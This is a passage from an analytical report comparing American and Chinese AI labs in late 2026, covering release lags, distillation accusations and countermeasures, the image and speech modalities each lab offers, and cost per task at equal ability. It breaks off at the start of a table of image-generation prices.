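The longest figure is the least certain, because the version that employees used in February may not have been the one Anthropic announced in April. None of these figures can confirm or refute scaling01's forecast that China would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027. That forecast was based on Epoch AI's index, on which Kimi K3 was much further behind.

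Nobody could evaluate Claude Mythos 5 independently, because Anthropic didn't release it to the public. Even a public release may not let outsiders measure everything a model can do. Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests, and evaluators could count a blocked task as a failure or pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. If safeguards lower an American model's score, a Chinese model can match that score sooner, and the measured lag understates the gap in what the labs can build.

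Outsiders can't correct for these delays, because they rarely know the internal dates for both sides. The February date for Mythos Preview comes from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model. scaling01 found no such dates for the other models in the comparison. Public information about Chinese labs' internal schedules comes mainly from anonymous sources, who have described planned launches but not when employees first had a working model.

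Adjusting only the American date would exaggerate the lag. If the American lab holds its finished model for h_US days before release, and the Chinese lab holds its model for h_CN days, then

lag between completion dates = lag between release dates + h_US − h_CN

In mid-July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1. If so, Anthropic held the model for at least six weeks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 52 days to about 97. But if Moonshot also held its model for six weeks, the lag would still be 52 days. Nobody outside Moonshot knows which figure is closer to the truth.

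scaling01 gives two reasons to expect American labs to hold their models for longer. He thinks they test safety much more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, and that this could add about a month to the real gap. He also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping back their best models in July because the law was unclear on releasing models with such abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both are guesses about motives, but both suggest a longer delay before release, so lags based on public releases probably understate how far ahead American labs are internally.

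### Distillation and a lab's own ability

A lab can stay close to a rival by doing good research or by learning from the rival's models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. The paper singles out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to stop. A lag in months measures both parts together. That is enough for a customer choosing a model, but it doesn't show how the lab would do if it lost access to American models.

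A lab that distills can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. American companies have made increasingly specific accusations of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). That month OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that it had seen signs of DeepSeek trying to distill its models. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, which is the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. According to CNAS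 (2026), Google has described similar activity without naming anyone.

The accusers have an interest in the dispute. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was urging tighter export controls while saying that distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a White House memo on the subject aims to keep access to leading models, and the competition around them, in line with American interests.

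Evidence also comes from outside the American labs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese organisations finding more sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. The practice isn't illegal and is common in other countries. Labs also distill their own models, and scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model that Anthropic distilled from Mythos Preview.

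This evidence makes it likely that Chinese labs used outputs from American models on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much they gained. An exchange could be a trivial question or a long worked solution. Converting 23 million exchanges into index points or months of lag would require comparing a Chinese model trained with American outputs to the same model trained without them, and nobody has published such a comparison.

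Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 is a distilled copy and says the improvement came mainly from an original architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026) reports this answer and lists new methods for training the model and for handling long texts, which it says Moonshot obviously couldn't have distilled. That is a fair point about the architecture, but it doesn't rule out distillation. The architecture determines how a model processes information, while distillation supplies examples for it to learn from, so a lab could invent the architecture and still take the examples from Claude.

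### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the tighter defences

OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences in September. They reportedly give suspicious users worse answers or pass their requests to weaker models, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Chinese researchers also suspect that the answers contain watermarks, hidden patterns that would identify text from an American model.

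Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro weeks later, after about two months in which Chinese labs had released few flagship models. She Zongming writes that critics could easily take this lull as confirmation that Chinese labs depended on distillation, because it came after American labs had strengthened their defences. She Zongming calls the launch the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese labs depend entirely on distillation.

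The launch shows that Moonshot could still improve a model quickly after September, but it is weak evidence that Moonshot didn't need outputs from American models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot had finished the expensive initial training before the defences tightened, and it could have used outputs collected earlier for the later training.

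Moonshot may also have found other models to learn from. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, and that Google's and Meta's latest models were attractive substitutes. If so, Moonshot's progress in October was partly independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not of American labs. Reuters doesn't say when Moonshot switched, so the change may have come too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro.

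The new model's results don't settle the question either. Its largest gains over Kimi K3 came in tasks with many steps.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
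| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks could produce this pattern without help from American models, but so could training on records of a stronger model working through such tasks.

A better test would be a flagship that a Chinese lab trained from the start under the new conditions. Z.ai planned to release one, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the safeguards were part of the reason. That suggests distillation mattered to Z.ai, although the claim comes from one anonymous person. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model about a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

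### The nine-month forecast

In late November, several outlets reported that the Chinese lag could grow. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the lag at "up to nine months" in its headline. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described an American clampdown on chips and distillation.

The nine-month figure seems to come from researchers at DeepSeek. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that in October they estimated that the lag of three to six months could grow to nine if American labs stopped distillation completely. The estimate implies that distillation may shorten the lag by about three to six months, not that Chinese labs will be nine months behind. The researchers are well placed to know how much their own lab relies on the outputs of American models, but may know less about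 Moonshot or Alibaba.

If Moonshot really has switched to Google's and Meta's models, American labs haven't stopped distillation completely. The estimate would apply in full only if every leading American lab had effective defences and Chinese labs couldn't get the same answers through other companies or from published collections.

The forecast also doesn't specify a test. Its starting range of three to six months is the one DeepSeek gave for its V4 model in April, based on reasoning tests. CAISI had already put V4 eight months behind, so a nine-month lag on CAISI's tests would be an increase of only one month. On the Progress Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind in December, a nine-month lag would mean the lag had tripled.

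Restrictions on chips are a separate threat, which the researchers' estimate doesn't seem to cover. Since 19 November, exporters have needed an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so most of the effect should come after mid-February 2027. KIberblick reports that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Z.ai is less exposed than Moonshot because it has started running its own data centre on Chinese chips.

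Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. By the formula for average lag, if a lab was always 1.7 months behind at launch, moving to a one-year gap between releases would raise its average lag from 4.7 months to 7.7 and its longest lag from 7.7 to 13.7. Moonshot could therefore be more than nine months behind for part of each year even if every new model were as close to the frontier at launch as Kimi K3.1 Pro was. In practice, smaller upgrades between major releases would shorten these lags.

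On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro will be nine months behind Fable 5.1 on 1 June 2027, so the lag will reach nine months if no Chinese lab has released a better model by then. That would probably require failures at several labs at once. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but its source expected the chip rule to delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. DeepSeek and Alibaba could also release a better model before June.

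A single measurement of nine months wouldn't prove a lasting decline either. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind the closed models in December 2024. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka calculates was only 130 days behind.

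## Which lab offers which modality

At least seven of the nine labs in the table below have a model that reads images, and six have a current image generator. Anthropic and Moonshot, the highest-scoring US and Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's text index, appear in neither of the large image-generation rankings. A comparison of the two countries on generated images therefore leaves out both labs.

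### Coverage in late 2026

OpenAI divides the modalities among several products. According to OpenAI's *Models*, all its latest general-purpose models accept text and images but output only text. The flagship can't take audio, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Other models produce images and voice, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* dates the newest of these, GPT-Image-2.6 and GPT-Live-1.1, to November 2026. OpenAI also has separate models for different speech tasks. ARY News' *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* describes the launch of one model for conversation, another for translation from more than 70 languages, and a third called GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

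In the table, "main" means a lab's general-purpose model has the ability, and "separate" means another model supplies it. A question mark means the lab may have the ability, but this is unconfirmed. The rows for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are based on the companies' own documentation, while most entries for the other labs are models that independent testers have run or ranked.

| Lab | Image input | Image output | Speech input | Speech output |
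|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Main | Separate (GPT-Image-2.6) | Separate (GPT-Live-1.1) | Separate (GPT-Live-1.1) |
| Anthropic | Main | Diagrams and charts only | In the apps | In the apps, with a bought-in voice |
| Google | Main | Separate (Nano Banana 2) | Main | Separate (Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS) |
| Meta | ? | Yes | ? | ? |
| DeepSeek | Main (V4.1-Flash) | None in the API | None in the API | None in the API |
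| Alibaba | Main (Qwen3.8-Max) | Separate (Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro) | Separate (Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR) | Separate (Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS) |
| Moonshot AI | Main (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | None in the rankings | Separate (Kimi-Audio-7B, an older model) | ? |
| Z.ai | Not in GLM-5.2 | Separate (GLM-Image) | ? | ? |
| ByteDance | Yes | Separate (Seedream 5.5) | Separate (Doubao) | ? |

A lab may support a modality only within tight limits, which a filled cell does not show. According to DeepSeek's *Vision*, the company's API shrinks every large image to roughly the pixel count of a 1,300 by 1,300 picture. In a 5,000 by 5,000 pixel scan, a letter 30 pixels high would shrink to about 8. This shrinking alone could make the model fail to read small print, however good it is at understanding images.

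Anthropic's best model, Fable, is not available in its voice mode. Anthropic's *Use voice mode* lists Opus, Sonnet and Haiku for spoken conversation, so Claude's highest text scores come from a model that users can't talk to by voice.

### Anthropic and DeepSeek across the row

Anthropic and DeepSeek offer the same modalities through their APIs. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs and text as the output for every current Claude model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also takes text and images and outputs text. DeepSeek's early September price list, *Models & Pricing*, contains no image generator or speech model.

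The labs differ in when they launched each ability and in what their apps can do.

| Ability | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Image input | March 2024, with Claude 3 | May 2026 in the app, August 2026 in the API |
| Image output | No photos or illustrations | No current product, but Janus-Pro in January 2025 |
| Speech input | May 2025, in the app | None in the API |
| Speech output | May 2025, in the app | None in the API |

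CometAPI's *Can Claude generate images* (2025) dates Claude's image input to Claude 3. DeepSeek's app offered image input to all users 26 months after Claude 3's release, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek rolls out image recognition feature ahead of V4.1 update* (2026). Developers got access in August 2026 through an experimental model, V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, which Caixin's *DeepSeek Enters the Multimodal AI Race with Experimental Vision Model* (2026) described as a step beyond the company's text models. DeepSeek's API launch came 29 months after Claude's.

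That figure greatly exaggerates the difference in ability. When DeepSeek released the experimental model, it reported results "close to Opus-4.8" on agent tasks that involve images. Opus 4.8 was then 12 weeks old. DeepSeek made the comparison itself and for only one kind of task, but a lab that enters a modality late can start near the current standard instead of first building models like its rivals' early ones.

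The 29-month figure also depends on what counts as a launch. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of Janus-Pro, the image model that Hong Kong testers found disappointing, which can both interpret and generate images. If a downloadable research model counts, DeepSeek had image input at most ten months after Claude 3, and it has also had an image generator, which Anthropic has never offered. For customers who want a finished product, the later dates are the relevant ones.

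### What a missing modality can mean

The simplest explanation for a gap in the table is that the lab can't build a good enough model. When Claude's voice mode launched, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude uses Elevenlabs technology for speech features* (2025) inferred that Anthropic either hadn't trained its own models on audio or hadn't reached the necessary quality, because it had named ElevenLabs as its supplier of synthetic speech. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*, a record of Anthropic's suppliers, still listed ElevenLabs for synthetic speech in June 2026.

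A company can also buy a component because it would rather spend its effort elsewhere. Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, said in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CPO* that the company was less interested in a chatty service for a billion users than in practical, professional work. He was content to let partners serve consumers, as Amazon does with its Alexa+ assistant, which uses Claude among other models. Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation* also says the company deletes users' recordings after transcribing them and doesn't train models on their voices. This evidence fits a decision to focus elsewhere better than a failed attempt to catch up, although a company that had tried and failed might describe its priorities the same way.

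Scarce computing power is a plausible reason why DeepSeek doesn't offer an image generator or a voice service. The company charges half price outside peak hours, which DeepSeek (2026) says is to balance demand. Its experimental vision model used at most 384 tokens per image, which limited the computing power needed to process each one. But DeepSeek hasn't given scarce computing power as its reason, and off-peak discounts are weak evidence about why it lacks these products.

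A lab may also have a model that foreign testers can't use. Gul recounts that ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance after film studios threatened to sue. Anyone who judged ByteDance by its products abroad during the pause would have missed one of the strongest video models. The gap in coverage mostly reflected copyright law rather than technical ability.

### Whether narrow coverage means a lab is behind

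The lack of an image or voice model is poor evidence about a lab's other abilities. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek sells an image generator or a speech model through its API, yet Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's text index in October, and CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind in the spring.

A model can score well on text and coding without accepting image input. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 can't read images, but in June it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, the highest of any open-weight model. MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K2.6, which can both read images, scored 44 and 43. GLM-5.2 also ranked second to Claude Fable 5 for building web pages, and Willison was impressed that it did so well without image input. A developer using it would still have to describe a faulty layout in words instead of showing it a screenshot.

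Image input matters more when a model has to operate software by looking at the screen. DeepSeek found that its experimental vision model matched the text-only V4-Flash on text but did much better on agent tasks with images. A lab without image input is therefore behind on these tasks, whatever the reason. Lacking an image generator affects office work much less, because the model can send image requests to another company's product.

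### Joint training and joined components

Models with the same entry in a coverage table can work very differently. In joint training, a model learns from text and another modality together, and both kinds of data adjust many of the same parameters. Developers can instead attach components to a finished text model. For images, these are usually an encoder and a small connecting network, which converts the encoder's output into a form the text model can use. Developers can freeze the text model, keeping its parameters fixed while the connecting network learns.

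People outside DeepSeek have added image input to its V4-Flash model. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4* connects the image encoder from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to a frozen copy of V4-Flash. A buyer would see a single model that accepts images, although its parts come from two rival labs.

Adding vision to a strong text model doesn't guarantee that it will understand images well. Another add-on for V4-Flash, described in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 Vision*, scored 54.6% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Alibaba's much older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.6% with only about 7 billion parameters, compared with V4-Flash's 284 billion. The add-on was an unfinished starting point and the two scores come from different set-ups, so the four-point difference means little. But if strong text ability were enough for understanding images, a text model as large as V4-Flash should have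 scored far higher.

Many models fall between the two designs. A lab can attach an encoder to a text model and then train the whole system further on pictures and text. DeepSeek's experimental model was developed from V4-Flash, according to the model card in Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*. Three weeks later DeepSeek advertised V4.1-Flash as having "native visual understanding". V4.1-Flash sends each token to six of 384 specialised sub-networks, known as experts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that the model uses a separate adjustment to choose experts for image tokens, so that pictures and text don't compete for the same ones. This shows that DeepSeek designed the text model with images in mind, but the word "native" leaves unclear how early in training the images came in.

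Product names are also a poor guide to how models were trained. Google sells Nano Banana 2 as an image generator, but Artificial Analysis' *Wan 2.6 Image* also lists the product's other name, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which places it in the same family as Google's text models. Two products can share most of their training, and a single product can combine parts that different companies trained. Outsiders can inspect the parts of an open-weight model, but they usually need the lab's own account to learn the order in which the lab trained them.

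How a voice product behaves gives some clues about whether it runs on one model or several. The Decoder's *Claude's voice mode now runs on Anthropic's most capable models* notes that OpenAI's GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, while Claude waits for the user to finish. One would expect a chain of separate models to wait, but a single model can also take turns, so this isn't conclusive. ElevenLabs' role in Claude's voice is better evidence, and it affects how to read a test result. If Claude's voice improved because ElevenLabs released a better model, a ranking that credited Anthropic would show the lab catching up in voice even though it had done nothing new there.

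### How missing entries bias comparisons

Rankings usually omit a lab that has no model in a modality instead of scoring it zero. The American lead over China is therefore measured between different labs in different modalities. Anthropic leads Moonshot on Artificial Analysis's text index, while OpenAI leads Alibaba in image generation. A larger gap in images would not show that any particular Chinese lab is weaker at images than at text.

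The image-understanding results have the same problem, because they cover only Chinese labs that had already built image input. The six Chinese models in Vals AI's tests came from four labs and, on average, did about as well on images as their text scores predicted. DeepSeek's V4 models, which NVIDIA lists as text-only, couldn't be tested, and neither could GLM-5.2. The typical leading Chinese model available in August was therefore worse at images than those six results suggest, since some couldn't read images at all.

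A country's average score can change a lot depending on how the analyst treats labs that don't offer a modality. If two labs in a country score 80% and 76% on an image test and two others have no image model, the average is 78% with the other two left out and 39% with them counted as zero. The higher average measures how good the country's image models are, and the lower one measures the score a customer could expect from a lab picked at random.

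A country's best score also depends on how many companies it has competing. Suppose image generators' ratings follow the same bell curve in two countries, with a standard deviation of 80 points, so the typical company is equally good in both. If one country has eight entrants and the other has four, the best of the eight will on average be rated about 32 points above the best of the four, enough to win 55% of head-to-head votes. China may benefit from this because so many of its companies build models. Artificial Analysis lists image generators from at least eight Chinese companies, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, and most of the eight are not leaders in text.

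That list of roughly 60 models includes none from Meta or DeepSeek, although both companies had models in Artificial Analysis's full ranking in late September, so even a lab's absence from a list needs checking.

Google and Alibaba can be compared in every modality because both have entries in all of them. In the second half of 2026, Google led in generated images and spoken conversation, and Alibaba led in transcribing English. Comparing the same two labs throughout can show that a lab's standing depends on the modality. A comparison of each country's best entries can't show this because the companies may change from one modality to the next. The same method can't be extended fully to Moonshot or Anthropic, which lack products in some modalities.

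## Price and cost at equal ability

By late 2026 the cheapest models at several levels of ability were American, despite Chinese models' reputation for being cheap. In November, Meta's Muse Ember scored higher on Artificial Analysis's text index than small models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, at about a quarter of their cost per task. Three months earlier, a DeepSeek model had been the cheapest at its level. Published comparisons also differ because some report the price per token, some the total cost of running a set of tests, and some the cost per finished task.

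### From token prices to the cost of a task

Developers usually charge for text models by the million tokens, and charge more for output than for input. They also discount cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. CAISI used these prices when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in spring 2026.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
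|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for new input and less for the other two, so the cheaper model depends on the job. For a request with 10,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, the costs are

V4 Pro: 0.01 × $1.74 + 0.02 × $3.48 = $0.087

GPT-5.4 mini: 0.01 × $0.75 + 0.02 × $4.50 = $0.098

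V4 Pro is 11% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini if both models write the same number of output tokens. If V4 Pro needs 30,000 output tokens to reach the answer, it costs $0.122, 25% more than GPT-5.4 mini. The two cost the same when V4 Pro writes about 23,000 tokens, 15% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

Caching matters even more for agents, because they resend their history at every step. Suppose an agent uses 200,000 new input tokens, 7.8 million cached input tokens and 300,000 output tokens. The job costs $1.51 with V4 Pro and $2.09 with GPT-5.4 mini. Without caching, it would cost $14.96 with V4 Pro and $7.35 with GPT-5.4 mini, so V4 Pro would go from 28% cheaper to about twice as expensive.

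A model can also have more than one list price. Muse Ember's prices triple for requests with more than 200,000 input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). Labs also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens isn't the same amount of text for every model.

In July 2026, four models scored about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index but differed in token efficiency, which is how few tokens a model needs for a given task. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 generated 94 million tokens to complete the index, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the only Chinese model of the four, generated 141 million (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task, compared with about $0.26 for Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.21 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

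A model's token efficiency can vary by task. Kimi K3 generated 21% fewer tokens than Kimi K2.6 on the whole index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it generated more on long office projects, at 120,000 tokens per task compared with 42,000. Moonshot had also raised its output price from $4 to $15 per million tokens, so the output for one project cost about $1.80 with Kimi K3 and $0.17 with Kimi K2.6.

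### Suites, solved tasks and fixed levels of ability

The cost of running a whole benchmark suite reflects these differences in token use. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that in early 2026, GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $547 to run, while GPT-5.2 scored 51 and cost $2,304. The Chinese model cost 76% less for nearly the same score.

A few long tasks can make up most of the cost of running a model through the index, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of short questions. It can still help show that a product name or price claim is misleading. Google said that Gemini 3.5 Flash often ran at less than half the cost of competing models, but *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that it cost more to run through the index than Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro.

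A suite's total cost, or its average cost per task, includes money spent on wrong answers but doesn't show what a right answer costs. That is

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / share of tasks solved

A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and solves 40% of tasks costs $0.25 per solved task. A model that costs $0.18 per attempt and solves 90% costs $0.20 per solved task, so it is cheaper despite the higher price per attempt. These figures leave out the cost of finding and repairing failures, which can be much larger than the price of the model if a person has to check the work.

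Another approach is to find the cheapest model that reaches a chosen level of ability. This comes closest to what most buyers want to know, but the answer depends on the level. In early August, Willison reported that DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 at about $0.028 per task, a tenth of the cost of several models that were no better. In early September, the cheapest model scoring at least 59 was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at $0.55, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A strict threshold also ignores near misses, so a model scoring 58 would not count even if it were almost free.

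Models with equal scores may not be substitutes. Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both score 36 on the current index. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember answered 21% of factual questions correctly and Haiku 5.5 answered 35%, though Muse Ember more often declined to answer instead of making something up. Someone who needs factual recall would therefore get a less capable model for Muse Ember's lower price.

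### Why cost per index point misleads

Dividing a model's cost by its score gives a result that, like a percentage gap, depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Suppose one model scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and costs $3.00 per task, while another scores 140 and costs $2.70. The first costs 2.00 cents per point and the second 1.93, so the second looks like better value. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the first would cost 6.00 cents per point and the second 6.75, so the first would look like better value.

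The Artificial Analysis index runs from 0 to 100, but a score of zero would only mean that a model had failed these particular tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's cost per point rose when the tests changed. According to Artificial Analysis, the model scored 55 and cost $2.11 per task on the version of the index in use at its launch, or 3.8 cents per point. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, which uses version 5.0.1, it scores 46 and costs $3.68 per task, or 8.0 cents per point. Moonshot's token prices were the same both times.

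Cost per point also treats all points as interchangeable. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists Muse Ember at 36 points and $0.14 per task, and Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, at 44 points and $6.95. The last eight points add $6.81 per task, about 49 times the cost of the first 36. A customer whose work needs the stronger model can't get the extra eight points at Muse Ember's cost per point.

### CAISI's comparisons of DeepSeek and OpenAI

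To compare costs at equal ability, CAISI first chose an American model similar to V4 Pro. It ruled out models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and its overall rating was close to V4 Pro's. For each benchmark, CAISI then compared the two models' costs on the tasks that both had solved.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in the comparison. Its cost per solved task ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the kind of work.

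Using only tasks that both models solved prevents a model from looking cheap just because it gives up early. But this leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the hardest tasks, which only one model solved. If V4 Pro tends to write at length before failing, customers would pay more for it than CAISI's figures suggest.

The seven benchmarks included neither of the held-out tests. CAISI dropped PortBench because its method couldn't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run. The models scored 44% and 41% on PortBench, so leaving it out probably didn't hide a large difference in ability, though it could have hidden a difference in cost.

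The filter on token prices is a more serious limitation. An American model that cost twice as much per token as V4 Pro but needed a third as many tokens would be cheaper per task, yet CAISI would have excluded it before measuring its token use. The result shows that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, but it is weaker evidence that V4 Pro was cheaper than every American model of similar ability.

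CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's earlier models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

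DeepSeek's improvement may not be the only reason for the reversal. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all raised token prices on newer models. The two CAISI comparisons also used different American models and different benchmarks, so they are better treated as separate results than as a trend.

### Text models in late 2026

Price changes can make a cost comparison out of date within days. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026, three weeks after launching it. If the cut applied to every kind of token, Luna's cost per task fell from $0.21 to about $0.04. That would make DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.028 per task, about a third cheaper than Luna, compared with 87% cheaper at Luna's old price.

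Axios reported that DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, a ratio of 89 to one. The ratio was about 64 to one on Artificial Analysis's figures for cost per task. Neither ratio compares models of equal ability, because Opus 4.8 scored about six points higher on the index, although Axios notes that V4 Flash came close to it on coding and agent tasks.

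Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model of the autumn, was cheap depends on which American model it is compared with. Willison lists its prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. 송's *키미 K3.1 프로* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task. The other American figures in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

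| Model | Lab | Index score, autumn 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | about $5.90 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 | $2.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | $3.26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 | $1.99 with launch discount, $3.98 without |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 52 | about $0.74 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on this index and cost less. But it cost almost three times as much per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored three points lower and had the same input and output prices. The most likely reason is that Kimi needed more tokens. Artificial Analysis described it as very verbose, with 150 million output tokens for the whole index against a median of 87 million.

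By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro looked expensive for its ability compared with newer American models. The next table uses version 5 of the index, so its scores and costs can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Model | Lab | Index score, version 5 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest effort | Google | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high effort | Google | about 60 | under $3.88 |
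| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | $3.68 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 28 | $0.58 |

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) shows how much cost can depend on the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons. At high effort, Neon matched Google's previous best model for less than half the cost and scored about 14 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cost roughly the same. The highest setting raised Neon's score by about a point and its cost by at least two-thirds.

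Muse Ember has a cost advantage even though its headline prices are the same as those of Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Artificial Analysis found that it wrote about a third as many tokens as Haiku 5.5 and that Meta charged 60% less for cached input. Cached input makes up most of the cost of Artificial Analysis's agent tests, so comparing only input and output prices would miss much of the difference.

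Costs also differ widely among American labs at similar ability. On a separate index of coding agents, Neon scored 59 at $6.86 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $12.61 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 at $15.47. A Chinese model would have a much larger price advantage over Anthropic's models than over Google's.

Cost per task also leaves out waiting time. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 39 minutes per index task, while Neon takes about 21 at its highest effort. Moonshot sells a faster version of Kimi that takes 16 minutes. Its token prices are double, except for cached input, but cost per task rises only 20%, presumably because cached input makes up most of the cost here too.

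Comparisons that match neither price nor ability are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which also campaigns for open models, found that in September the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Whether that was a good deal depends on the price of a closed model with the same score as the open one, which could have been far less than 60% of the leader's price.

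### Generated images

Comparing the cost of image models at equal ability means comparing the prices of models that voters rate similarly. Artificial Analysis lists what each developer charged in late September for 1,000 square images of about a million pixels each.

| Model | Lab | Rating | Price per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
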